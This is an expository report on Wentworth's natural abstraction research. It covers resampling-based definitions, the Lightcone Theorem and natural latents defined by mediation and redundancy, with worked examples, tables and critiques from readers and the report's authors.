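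Information lasts longer under resampling when there are more records of it. Suppose, in a variation added here, that many clerks record the same coin toss, each with a 10% chance of error, and someone then takes the coin away. A redrawn record will usually match the majority of the others. A run of unlucky draws can still change the majority from heads to tails, but a lasting change takes about 3,700 draws on average with 11 records and about 10²⁴ with 101. No exact constraint protects the majority, but with 101 records nobody will ever run the sampler long enough to lose it.

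Wentworth acknowledged that both answers, nothing and nearly everything, are correct in a sense. If every combination of values has some chance of occurring, resampling a finite system eventually erases all information about its starting state. But the time this takes often grows exponentially with the number of variables. He therefore set out to study infinitely large systems, in which that information can persist forever.

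### Measuring a stick

Resampling infinitely many times creates its own difficulty, which Wentworth illustrated with n measurements of a stick of length L. Each measurement has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, and nothing else is known about the length. Each round of resampling redraws L given the measurements, then redraws all the measurements given the new L.

The new length differs from the old average of the measurements by about σ/√n. The new average then differs from the new length by about σ/√n. Each round therefore adds 2σ²/n to the variance, and after t rounds the average has typically drifted by

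σ√(2t/n)

The table gives this drift for several values of n and t.

| Rounds | 100 measurements | 10,000 measurements | 1,000,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4σ | 0.14σ | 0.014σ |
| 10,000 | 14σ | 1.4σ | 0.14σ |
| 1,000,000 | 141σ | 14σ | 1.4σ |

If the number of rounds is fixed and the number of measurements goes to infinity, the drift shrinks to zero and the length counts as abstract information. If the number of measurements is fixed and the number of rounds goes to infinity, the drift grows without bound and the length is lost. If both grow at the same rate, as on the diagonal of the table, the drift stays at 1.4σ. "Infinitely many variables, resampled for an infinite time" therefore has no definite meaning until we choose the order of the limits.

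Wentworth knew this, and wrote that he was "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". For practical purposes, he proposed counting the length as abstract because it takes so long to disappear. This is sensible, but the definition then needs a timescale, which the procedure doesn't provide.

Some information also lasts much longer than other information with the same number of copies. With 101 measurements, the length drifts by σ in about 50 rounds, while 101 error-prone records preserve a yes-or-no fact for about 10²⁴ draws. A mutation's frequency behaves more like the length. If 10% of 10,000 genomes have the mutation, its frequency will drift by about four percentage points over 100 rounds. Over a single long timescale, the yes-or-no facts about a system could survive while most of its measurable quantities are lost.

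### Two theorems about networks

Most of Wentworth's argument concerns networks in which each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbours, as adjacent chunks of metal do in a gear. He proposed two theorems about these networks.

According to the first, resampling preserves locality. If the original distribution factorizes over a network, then so does P(X∞ | X⁰), the distribution of the long-run state given the starting state. For example, someone who already knows the gear's overall rotation could add detail about the vibrations of one chunk by looking only at the chunks next to it.

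The second theorem is the replacement for the Telephone Theorem. Let F(X⁰) be a summary that contains everything the long-run state reveals about the starting state:

P(X∞ | X⁰) = P(X∞ | F(X⁰))

Then, for every infinite sequence of nested, non-overlapping Markov blankets B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on,

I(B₁; Bₙ | F) → 0 as n → ∞

Given the gear's rotation, the rattling of one chunk is nearly independent of that of a distant chunk, if resampling conserves only the rotation.

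The main gain from the change of definition was that nobody has to choose a sequence of blankets first. The Telephone Theorem gives a separate summary for each sequence. In the earlier example of a device that sends one bit to the left along a cable and another to the right, the theorem gives one bit or the other, depending on the direction. Resampling conserves both bits, because each has perfect copies all along its half of the cable, so F contains both.

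To prove the second theorem, Wentworth applied the Telephone argument to the long-run state with X⁰ held fixed. Only deterministic constraints can carry information through infinitely many layers. Resampling conserves the value of any such constraint, so X⁰ already determines that value. Once X⁰ is known, the constraints therefore carry no further information between distant layers.

This proof needs the first theorem, which ensures that the blankets of the original network are still blankets once X⁰ is fixed. Wentworth later told Jenner and colleagues that his proof sketch for the first theorem was incorrect and that the theorem itself might be wrong.

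The sketch shows that each variable in the long-run state depends on the rest only through its neighbours. It then uses the Hammersley-Clifford theorem to conclude that the distribution factorizes over the network. The usual form of that theorem requires every combination of values to have positive probability. A finite system conserves something forever only when some combinations are impossible, so the requirement fails in exactly the cases of interest.

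A counterexample, added here, shows that the gap is real. Sixty clocks stand in a ring, each with only an hour hand that points to one of the 12 hours. Each clock must be within one hour of both its neighbours, and all arrangements that obey this rule are equally likely. Someone who walks once around the ring sees the hour hand make a whole number of net turns. Changing a single clock cannot change that number, so resampling conserves it.

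Suppose that two clocks on opposite sides of the ring both point to 12. In the original distribution, the two half-rings between them are then independent. Once we also know the conserved quantity, which is that the whole ring makes exactly one turn, the halves become dependent, because if one makes a full turn, the other must make none. They touch only at the two clocks whose values are fixed, so this dependence makes the first theorem false for this ring.

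The example shows why the second theorem needs a better proof, though it doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns only layers that are extremely far apart. Jenner and colleagues argued informally that F contains the Telephone summary for every sequence of blankets. But a larger summary can create dependence as well as remove it, so containing the Telephone summary isn't enough to guarantee independence.

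A result related to the second theorem has been proved rigorously for infinite lattices in mathematical physics, which gives grounds for optimism. In the standard model of a flat magnet below its critical temperature, most atoms point up or most point down, and changing a finite number of atoms cannot alter the majority direction. Given this direction, the states of two atoms approach independence as the distance between them grows.

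The failure of the first proof undermined Wentworth's plan for computing abstractions. He had hoped to combine locality with another of his results, the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which shows that when a small summary of a sparsely connected system exists, most of the probability distribution takes a simple standard form. He estimated that computing a system's abstractions would then take time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of variables. According to Jenner and colleagues, the argument for the standard form depended on the faulty theorem, and Wentworth came to think there was an 80% chance that its conclusion was wrong.

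### Lang's objections

In a comment on *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Leon Lang objected that the procedure is unsatisfactory whether the number of variables is finite or infinite. With finitely many, it generally conserves nothing. With infinitely many from the start, the information shared between X⁰ and X∞ may well be infinite, in which case no small summary can hold it. For example, an infinite row of separate coins, each with its own perfect record, conserves infinitely many bits.

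A finite version may still be possible. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* suggests looking for plateaus in I(X⁰; Xᵗ), long periods in which almost no information is lost. The 101 records of a coin toss have a very clear plateau. After about a thousand draws, the information about which clerks made mistakes is gone, and what remains is almost exactly one bit, the majority verdict. I(X⁰; Xᵗ) then stays near one bit for most of the 10²⁴ draws. The measurements of the stick have no plateau, because the length starts to drift at once and never stops.

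Lang also pointed out that the second theorem assumes F. The proof doesn't show that F is small for any realistic system, and the complete starting state always satisfies the definition. The first part of the natural abstraction hypothesis says that a much smaller summary captures the information relevant far away. Wentworth had written that this part was "now basically proven", while noting that he hadn't yet dealt with the size of the summary. Jenner and colleagues replied that the size of the summary was the whole claim. Wentworth later agreed that he had gone too far.

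The third objection is about what resampling means in the physical world. The atoms in a gear have particular velocities, and nobody redraws them. The new values come from a probability distribution, which Lang took to represent somebody's knowledge. If so, observers with different knowledge could arrive at different abstractions, which would then not be natural in the intended sense.

This problem is less severe over a finite number of rounds than in the infinite limit. Suppose one observer is certain that the record of a coin toss is correct, and another allows a one-in-a-million chance of error. In the limit, the first observer keeps the whole bit and the second keeps nothing, but after 1,000 rounds the second still has 0.98 bits. Observers with similar beliefs will therefore agree about what survives a moderate number of rounds, though this doesn't help if their beliefs are very different.

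Replying to another reader, Wentworth said he started from a "God's eye" model of the world. He expected that an agent inside this world could usefully measure only the world's natural abstractions. He planned to find those first and then ask which models of the world are compatible with them. This doesn't answer Lang's question, because a complete view of the gear would leave no uncertainty from which to draw new values.

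### The Lightcone Theorem

Wentworth's 2023 result does without infinite limits. *The Lightcone Theorem* starts with a finite network and runs a resampler on it for a chosen number of steps, T. Each step redraws a set of variables, no two of them adjacent, using the current values of their neighbours. The starting state X⁰ follows the network's own distribution, so the final state X = Xᵀ does too. The theorem states:

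*Given X⁰, any sets of variables in X that are at least 2T links apart in the network are exactly independent.*

A link joins two variables that interact directly. In a causal diagram, where arrows point from causes to effects, two causes of the same effect also count as adjacent.

The name comes from relativity, where the light cone of an event contains everything that light from the event can reach. In the resampler, influence travels at most one link per step, so the final value of a variable depends only on the starting state and the random draws made close enough to reach it in time. A draw at the last step affects only the variable being redrawn, a draw one step earlier can also affect its neighbours, and a draw at the first step can affect variables up to T − 1 links away. Two variables 2T links apart therefore have no random draws in common. Once X⁰ is fixed, those draws are the only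 source of randomness, so the two variables are independent.

A reader suggested this short proof in the comments, and Wentworth agreed that it probably worked. His own proof is more roundabout. He imagines a second resampler that never redraws the variables exactly T links from a chosen region. These variables keep their values from X⁰ and completely separate the region from everything beyond them, so the inside and the outside are independent given X⁰. The effects of holding them fixed cannot reach the region or anything 2T links away from it within T steps. Both resamplers therefore produce the same values in those two places, so the two places are also independent given X⁰ in the original process.

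In an example added for this report, 100 bits sit in a row, each a copy of the one before with a 1% chance of error. The resampler alternates between redrawing the odd-numbered bits and the even-numbered bits, starting with the odd, for ten steps (T = 10). The final value of bit 50 depends on the starting values of bits 40 to 60 and on random draws at bits 41 to 59. The final value of bit 70 depends on random draws at bits 61 to 79. These two sets of draws don't overlap, so the final values are independent given X⁰. In the original row, bits 50 and 70 share 0.35 bits of information. By the theorem, the final values of bits 1, 21, 41, 61 and 81 are also mutually independent given X⁰. For T = 50, the theorem doesn't apply to any pair of bits in this row, since no two are 100 links apart.

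The drawback of X⁰ is its size, since it is another complete state of the system. Bit 60 alone is a Markov blanket between bits 50 and 70, so conditioning on it would be enough to make those two independent. X⁰ has the advantage of working for all sufficiently distant sets at once, including those that contain bit 60. But nobody would call a second copy of the whole row an abstraction of it.

Wentworth's next step was to keep only the part of X⁰ that makes a difference to X. He defined a new variable Λ, which records the log probability of every possible final state given X⁰:

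Λ(X⁰) = (x ↦ ln P[X = x | X⁰])

This is the smallest exact summary, but exactness keeps it from being very small. In the row of 100 bits, the first step redraws the odd-numbered bits, so their starting values no longer matter. But any two starting patterns that differ in the 50 even-numbered bits lead to different probabilities for the final state, no matter how many steps the resampler runs. More steps make these differences extremely small, but Λ still records all 50 bits.

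Wentworth named approximation and efficient representation as the two main open problems. One way to approximate Λ is to decompose the resampler's transition matrix into features of the starting state, ranked by how slowly they fade. He found that this method fit poorly with information measures, because logarithms diverge as probabilities approach zero.

Wentworth also considered dividing most of the system into large regions at least 2T links apart. Given Λ, the log probabilities of these regions add up exactly. In a very long row with T = 10, the gaps between regions of 1,000 bits would contain only about 2% of the bits. Physicists often ignore boundaries like these, but he called doing so "extremely sketchy" and was still working out when it was justified.

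### Whether the theorem is about abstraction

One reader found the theorem obvious and doubted that it had much to do with abstraction. It seemed only to permit ignoring information that had not had time to have any influence, whereas people who use abstractions ignore much information that could have mattered, because in practice it behaves like noise.

Wentworth agreed that the result was obvious in hindsight. But he replied that the resampler discards a lot of information between X⁰ and X, and that this information could have mattered before noise wiped it out. He wanted to remove that information from X⁰ while keeping distant parts independent.

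The reader then asked why this required the theorem, since a resampler that starts from the right distribution also ends with it, and one could still study what information it loses along the way. The reader also raised a problem for both approaches. Suppose one end of a long chain holds a fair coin toss and every later variable is a perfect copy. Once X⁰ is fixed, the far end is fixed too, so it is no longer distributed like a fair coin. The reader asked how X⁰ can be a latent variable that generates X if fixing it changes the distribution.

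Wentworth answered with a biased die. Given the bias, the rolls are independent, and their distribution is different from what it was before anyone knew the bias. This is how a latent variable should behave. Only the average over all the possible biases has to reproduce the original distribution of the rolls:

P[X] = Σ P[Λ] P[X₁ | Λ] P[X₂ | Λ] …

X⁰ plays the same role, except that it makes only distant parts independent. The reader accepted this explanation but still considered the theorem "a nice concrete example" and not obviously a foundation.

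The reader's doubt seems justified. The theorem guarantees independence, but Λ would be an abstraction because it loses detail, and the theorem doesn't quantify that loss. It holds equally well for a perfectly copied bit and a row of nearly random bits. Increasing T removes more detail but also increases the distance at which independence begins, and the theorem doesn't show how favorable this trade-off is for any particular system.

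Another commenter worried that people could draw the boundaries of the distant regions anywhere and get different abstractions. Wentworth hoped that all reasonable choices of boundaries would give approximately the same Λ when T was large enough. He said that Λ contained all the abstractions at one scale, and that dividing it into separate concepts was a different problem.

The exchange over the die also showed that he was now looking for a different kind of object. In 2020, the summary was a function of the system. X⁰ need not be a function of X, because the resampler's exact starting state may not be recoverable from its final state. X⁰ is instead a latent variable, chosen because it makes parts of the system independent. Resampling later became a tool for constructing such latents, as in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

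## The later view: an abstraction mediates between chunks and can be read from each

X⁰, the starting state in the Lightcone Theorem, makes distant parts of a system independent, but it is as large as the system. Independence alone doesn't limit how much a latent can contain. The later view sets a limit by also requiring that each chunk of the system be enough, by itself, to determine the latent. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

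*A visual guide to natural latents* illustrates this with a field of tulips and sunflowers. The sunflowers are yellow and mostly over 1.5 metres tall, and the tulips are red and under a metre. Across the whole field, a plant's colour predicts its height well, but within either species the two are unrelated. Either colour or height is enough to identify the species. The species therefore captures "all and only" the information that colour and height share.

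### The two conditions

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the chunks and Λ a latent. *Mediation* is the condition that the chunks are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell measure its error by KL divergence:

D( P(X, Λ) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁ | Λ) … P(Xₙ | Λ) ) ≤ ε_med

With two chunks, this divergence equals I(X₁;X₂ | Λ), the information about one chunk that the other still provides to someone who knows Λ.

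*Redundancy* is the condition that every single chunk determines Λ. Its error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who has seen only one chunk:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red for every i

Suppose the flowers' height and colour each have ten possible values, five for each species. The species are equally common, and every combination within a species is equally likely. Height and colour then share one bit of information. The table gives the errors for five candidate latents.

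| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, from height | Redundancy error, from colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Species | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Species and an unrelated coin flip | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact height | 0 | 0 | 2.32 |
| Exact height and exact colour | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

Only the species passes both tests. The constant fails mediation because it contains too little information, and the last three latents fail redundancy because they contain too much.

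Both conditions require only a list of chunks, such as the height and colour of a plant, and a joint distribution. They don't involve a network, a distance or a limit.

The 2023 version had the same mediation condition but a weaker form of redundancy:

I(Λ; Xᵢ | all the other chunks) ≤ ε for every i

The 2023 test is more lenient than the later condition in two ways. An observer may use all the remaining chunks together instead of just one, and they need not be able to determine Λ as long as the missing chunk would not improve their estimate. For example, the species combined with an unrelated coin flip passes the 2023 test perfectly but fails the later condition by one bit, because neither height nor colour helps anyone guess the coin.

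*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced the later definition in July 2024, which made the proofs shorter and the error bounds better. The new definition is more demanding, and its proofs can't use a technique from 2023 that replaced a latent with a fresh random draw given the observations. A latent that meets the later condition always meets the earlier one, since one chunk can't remove more uncertainty about Λ than there was to begin with. The reverse is much harder to prove. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave a proof for two chunks in 2025, but it contained an error. A computer-checked proof followed in August 2026.

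The stricter form also changed what the theory guarantees. In a draft dated March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell asked when one observer's latents "can be faithfully expressed" in terms of another's. In the September paper, they asked when one observer's latents are a function of the other's, which is a clearer and stronger requirement.

### A mediator determines whatever every chunk reveals

The central theorem concerns two latents that may be quite different. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ with error ε_med, and Λ′ is redundant across them with error ε_red. Then Λ nearly determines Λ′:

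H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Λ to a pipe between the two chunks. If information can pass between the chunks only through the pipe, anything present in both must have gone through it.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams. They start from the mediation diagram and attach two copies of Λ′, one to each chunk. Each copy adds ε_red to the error. They then drop the chunks, leaving Λ connected to two copies of Λ′, which is how they write "Λ determines Λ′".

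The same result takes only a few lines of entropy algebra:

1. H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)
2. H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁) ≤ H(Λ′ | X₁) ≤ ε_red
3. I(Λ′;X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′, X₂;X₁ | Λ)
4. I(Λ′, X₂;X₁ | Λ) = I(X₂;X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁ | Λ, X₂)
5. I(X₂;X₁ | Λ) ≤ ε_med
6. I(Λ′;X₁ | Λ, X₂) ≤ H(Λ′ | Λ, X₂) ≤ H(Λ′ | X₂) ≤ ε_red

Line 1 splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that learning X₁ would remove and a part that would remain. The remaining part is small because X₁ nearly determines Λ′, and knowing Λ as well can't increase the uncertainty on average (line 2).

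The rest of the proof bounds the part that X₁ would remove. Line 3 replaces Λ′ with the pair of Λ′ and X₂, which has at least as much information about X₁ as Λ′ alone. Line 4 splits this information into what X₂ provides about X₁ and what Λ′ adds once X₂ is known. The first amount is the mediation error (line 5). The second is small because X₂ nearly determines Λ′, so X₁ can provide little more information about it (line 6). Adding the bounds from lines 2, 5 and 6 gives the theorem.

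With more than two chunks, we can apply the proof to any two of them and ignore the others. Ignoring chunks never increases the mediation error, so the bound doesn't grow with the number of chunks. The 2023 bound did grow, because its proof had to use the weaker redundancy condition once for every chunk.

The proof also holds no matter how the two latents are related. The 2023 version had to assume that the latents are connected only through the observed system. Even with that assumption, it showed only that Λ′ adds almost nothing about the system once Λ is known. It couldn't show that Λ determines Λ′, because Λ′ might include an unrelated coin flip.

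### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

Now suppose Λ satisfies both conditions, and compare it with other latents. If M is any other mediator, with error δ_med, the theorem gives

H(Λ | M) ≤ δ_med + 2ε_red

So every mediator nearly determines Λ, which makes Λ the smallest mediator. For example, two chunks of a gas in a fixed container are independent given the temperature. They are also independent given the temperature together with the result of an unrelated die roll, or given the complete microscopic state of one chunk. Each of these larger mediators determines the temperature.

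Next, let R be any other redundant latent, with error δ_red. With the roles reversed, the theorem gives

H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2δ_red

So Λ is also the largest redundant latent, in the sense that it nearly determines all the others. For example, an observer can tell from either chunk whether the gas is above 50 °C, and anyone who knows the temperature can tell too.

Any two natural latents over the same chunks therefore contain the same information, though they may express it differently, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do with temperature. If all their errors are at most ε, each determines the other to within 3ε bits. The 2020 definition also picked out a smallest summary, but that summary depended on which parts of the system counted as far away. The later definition fixes the chunks from the start, and its two conditions set lower and upper limits on the information in the latent.

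In all these results, "determines" means only that little entropy remains. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether this implies that some function gives the right value with high probability. It does, because the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the remaining entropy in bits (a standard inequality in information theory). If 0.1 bits remain, the best guess is right at least 95% of the time.

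### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example shows what the theorem can guarantee about finite data. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The chunks X₁ and X₂ are the two batches. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between the batches with no error. The redundant latent is the median of the first batch, which the second batch determines only approximately, because a nearly fair coin may favour heads in one batch and tails in the other. The first batch determines it exactly.

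Only the number of heads in each batch matters for this error. Let N₁ and N₂ be those numbers, and let n = 1,000. Before any flips, every value of N₂ from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. Given N₂, the probability of N₁ is

P(N₁ | N₂) = (n + 1) C(n, N₁) C(n, N₂) / [(2n + 1) C(2n, N₁ + N₂)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Summing this over all N₁ of at least 500 gives the probability that the first median is heads. (An exact tie counts as heads.) Wentworth and Lorell computed the entropy of the first median for each N₂ and averaged the results, which gave a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. With no mediation error, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

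They leave it as an exercise to show that the true bound is half that. The proof above shows this if we keep the two redundancy errors separate. The error from the first batch is zero because Carol computed the median from it, so only the 0.058 bits from the second batch remain.

The table compares these bounds with the actual uncertainty about the median for someone who knows the bias. The two bounds for 1,000 flips are from the paper, and the other figures come from a normal approximation made for this report.

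| Flips per batch | Redundancy error | General bound | Actual uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 bits | 0.37 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0037 | 0.0013 |

The general bound is about three times too high in every row, but it is still useful. With 1,000 flips, it implies that someone who knows the bias can guess the median with at most a 6% chance of error. The actual chance is about 1.3%.

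By contrast, Wentworth got only weak results from adding error terms to his limit arguments. For a finite chain of blankets, the Telephone argument guarantees that some step loses little information, but it doesn't identify which one. Carol's result concerns two particular batches and a particular variable, and its errors simply add.

The median satisfies redundancy quite well, but it is not a natural latent. By this report's own calculation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits, and still about 2.9 bits given the median. Someone who knows only that heads were in the majority can still learn a lot about the second batch from the first, such as whether to expect 520 heads or 900.

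The same arithmetic applies to two chunks of gas in a real box, each with 10¹⁸ molecules near 300 kelvin, if we treat the molecules' velocities as independent given the temperature. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature to within about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ kelvin. If Λ′ is the temperature rounded to the nearest thousandth of a kelvin, its redundancy error is about 0.0006 bits, because the rounded value is in doubt only when the temperature is very close to a rounding boundary. Any exact mediator between the chunks therefore determines the rounded temperature to within about 0.0013 bits.

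Unlike anything in the earlier view, this is a finite statement about a real system with a stated error. But the rounded temperature is a poor mediator by the same standard. Both chunks still reveal the digits lost in rounding, so they share about 9 bits given the rounded temperature. This is tiny compared with the information in a chunk, but not close to zero. Rounding to more digits reduces the mediation error but increases the redundancy error.

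### Why the exact frequencies fail

The face frequencies from many rolls of a die fail both conditions for a natural latent, even though they estimate the die's bias very well and the rolls are independent given the bias.

Wentworth and Lorell explained in 2023 that someone who knows the exact frequencies and all the rolls but one can work out the missing roll by finding which face is one short. The rolls are therefore strongly dependent given the frequencies, so mediation fails. Weak redundancy also fails, because nobody can calculate the exact frequencies without the last roll.

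The remedy is to draw a bias at random from the distribution of plausible biases given all the rolls. By construction, the drawn bias has the same statistical relationship to the rolls as the true bias does. The rolls are therefore exactly independent given the drawn bias, even though it came from the rolls.

The table, calculated for this report, shows the size of the difference for Carol's two batches. It compares the exact fraction of heads in all 2,000 flips with a bias drawn at random from its distribution given those flips. The redundancy errors are for the 2023 condition.

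| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error (2023 form) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fraction of heads | 5.1 bits | 6.1 bits |
| Randomly drawn bias | 0 | 0.5 |

The exact fraction does worse than no latent at all. The two batches share 3.9 bits with no latent and 5.1 bits given the exact fraction, because the total number of heads and the count in one batch determine the count in the other. If there were 1,040 heads in total and 515 in the first batch, there must have been 525 in the second.

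The randomly drawn bias avoids this only because it is imprecise. For a nearly fair coin, it typically differs from the exact fraction by about one percentage point, or 22 heads in 2,000 flips. This difference is enough to hide the exact total without losing much information about the coin. Reconstructing a missing flip requires the last digits of the exact fraction, which are almost useless for estimating the bias. Wentworth and Lorell warned that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents usually come from this point.

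The 2025 definition needs a different remedy. A bias drawn at random with unlimited decimal places fails strong redundancy completely, because nobody can determine it from one batch of rolls. The bias is therefore rounded instead, which is why the later work describes it as natural only "to reasonable precision". As with the gas, the precision has to be a compromise between the two errors. The strong form also needs rolls grouped into large batches, because a single roll gives almost no information about the bias.

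### Translating between two models

The most ambitious use of these results is to draw conclusions about the inside of a mind from the predictions it makes. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* imagines two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about a long list of numbers from 1 to 6. Alice thinks of the numbers as rolls of a biased die. Bob uses a large neural network whose internal workings are a mess. Alice finds that the die's bias mediates between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, and that she can estimate it reasonably well from either group. She can then draw three conclusions about Bob's network without having seen it:

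- Any set of activations (the values that the network computes internally) that mediates between the two groups must encode the bias, possibly along with other information.
- If someone can read certain activations from either group alone, the bias must determine those activations. They might, for example, encode only how often a 1 or a 2 comes up.
- Activations that do both are equivalent to the bias.

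These are the minimality, maximality and equivalence results, applied to two models instead of one.

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same joint distribution to X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. The theorem states that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

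The "if" direction is minimality again, since every mediator determines a natural latent. For the "only if" direction, Bob can use a copy of X₁ as his latent. This copy mediates between X₁ and X₂, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. If Alice's guarantee covers this choice, X₁ must determine her latent. Bob could also use a copy of X₂, so X₂ must determine her latent too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition. By the same argument, if Alice's guarantee holds to within ε bits for every exact mediator, her redundancy error is at most ε.

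The necessity half depends on letting Bob use latents that no sensible modeller would choose, such as a copy of the first 100 numbers, which is a valid mediator but a poor model of the dice. If Alice knew that Bob used only compact latents, she might still be able to translate concepts that fail the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this limit when they describe their conditions as the most general ones "absent further constraints".

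The sufficiency half needs Alice's latent to be redundant and Bob's to be a mediator. It also assumes that Alice's latent is a mediator, but never uses this assumption. The thousandth-of-a-kelvin temperature therefore translates almost perfectly, despite its mediation error of 9 bits. Requiring Alice's latent to be a mediator is still useful because it guarantees that the latent includes everything the two chunks share. Redundancy alone does not guarantee this, since a constant is perfectly redundant and translates into any model but contains no information.

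### The case for the later view

Wentworth and Lorell begin with the problem, associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two theories can make exactly the same predictions yet have nothing in common internally. Yet people do understand one another. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have found most of the candidate meanings before hearing the words. Researchers find recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and networks trained separately often develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell claim that their theory gives conditions under which such agreement is guaranteed, rather than just common. They call it a first step that offers "any mathematical foothold at all" on the problem.

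This would be useful in science as well as in AI. A physicist in 1850 could not have known what would replace Newtonian gravity. But suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and one of its concepts is a natural latent over them. Any later theory that makes the same predictions, and whose latents explain how the two parts are related, must then contain the old concept in some form. Scientists could in principle check whether a concept is a natural latent before anyone has thought of the new theory.

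*Why Care About Natural Latents?* distinguishes two kinds of interpretability research. The easier kind simplifies a network into an equivalent circuit. The harder and more valuable kind matches something inside the network to something in the world that people have a concept of. The same problem arises with human values. People cared about things like friends and trees long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and an AI system that is supposed to act on those values needs to find the corresponding concepts in its own model of the world.

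Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why many different minds might use natural latents even if they don't intend to communicate. A system that predicts one part of the world from another, but can pass only a little information between them, has reason to use the smallest mediator. A system that must keep working when some of its inputs fail has reason to track information it can get from any one of them. Both arguments are plausible but unproven. The proofs establish how natural latents relate to other latents, not whether a particular brain or network has any.

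The authors expect everyday concepts such as cars, rolling and orange-ness to each need several natural latents, not just one, with each latent natural over different variables. For now, they regard natural latents as a foundation for richer structures that they have yet to build.

### What the observers must already agree on

The translation theorem allows for errors in the latents, but it requires Alice's and Bob's distributions over the observables to match exactly. This report adds a partial fix, which is to carry Alice's latent over into Bob's distribution and check its redundancy there. If their probabilities differ by at most one in a million for every event involving the chunks, the redundancy error of a yes-or-no latent changes by at most about 0.00002 bits. The theorem then applies within Bob's own model, with slightly larger errors.

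But agreement about every event is a demanding standard for large chunks, because small disagreements add up. Suppose Alice is sure that a coin has a 50% chance of heads, and Bob is sure that the chance is 50.1%. They nearly agree about a single flip, but their probabilities of getting more than 500,500 heads in a million flips differ by about 68 percentage points. Small disagreements about each molecule in a chunk of gas can add up in the same way.

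One reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* worried that an AI might learn from many variables that people can't learn much from. The reply was that the theorem allows for this, as long as the AI and people agree about the particular part of the world in question. This assumption is more realistic than agreement about everything, but it limits the theorem to concepts that both can read from that part.

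They must also divide that part into the same chunks, an assumption that Wentworth and Lorell call crucial. Suppose, in an example added here, that two clerks each write down the results of the same two fair coin tosses, making four entries in all. If each chunk is one clerk's entries, both chunks contain both results, and the natural latent is the pair of results. If one chunk is both entries for the first toss and the other is both entries for the second, the chunks are independent, and the natural latent is a constant. Two observers who agree on all four entries can therefore end up with a natural latent that contains two bits of information or none, depending on how they group the entries.

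## Whether the definitions select the same variable

For two chunks, an exact natural latent comes down to an equation. Each chunk must determine the latent, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

with probability 1, and the chunks must be independent once this common value is known. As Wentworth and Lorell show, the converse holds too. If two variables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them, that value is a natural latent.

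The Telephone Theorem contains an equation of the same form, f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁), between successive Markov blankets. This resemblance is the best reason to expect the two definitions to agree. But the two equations have to meet different requirements:

| | Telephone Theorem | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| What the shared value must carry | Everything the two layers reveal about the origin | Everything the chunks reveal about each other |
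| Where it must be readable | In distant layers | In every chunk |
| When the equation must hold | Possibly only in the limit | For the actual chunks |

Suppose a player in the game of Telephone adds a joke to the message and the next player repeats it. Both whispers contain the joke, so a natural latent between them must include it. The joke contains no information about the original message, so the Telephone constraint need not include it.

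Information theorists studied equations like f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) long before Wentworth did. The documentation of dit, a software library, explains the problem as a game in which isolated players each see one variable and must all write down the same symbol. The *Gács–Körner common information* is the entropy of the most informative symbol they can agree on. The *Wyner common information* is the least information a latent can contain about two variables while making them conditionally independent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out that mutual information lies between these two measures, and that an exact natural latent exists only if all three quantities are equal.

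We can find what two players can agree on by listing the values of X₁ in one column and those of X₂ in another, and drawing a line between any two values that can occur together. A shared symbol must be the same for all values that the lines connect, so if every value of X₁ can occur with every value of X₂, the players can agree only on a constant. This makes the exact definition very sensitive to noise. A fair bit and its perfect copy share one bit by all three measures. If a random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the mutual information is still 0.955 bits, but the Gács–Körner information is zero.

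The two definitions are fragile in different ways. In the Telephone Theorem, a 1% error at every step eventually destroys a message, while a single error at the start does little harm. But that single error rules out an exact natural latent between the two ends.

### Gas, magnets and a slow switch

For a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, the definitions select the same variable, temperature. If the blankets are the layers of gas between two well-separated chunks, only the temperature is preserved through the layers. Temperature is also the natural latent between the chunks.

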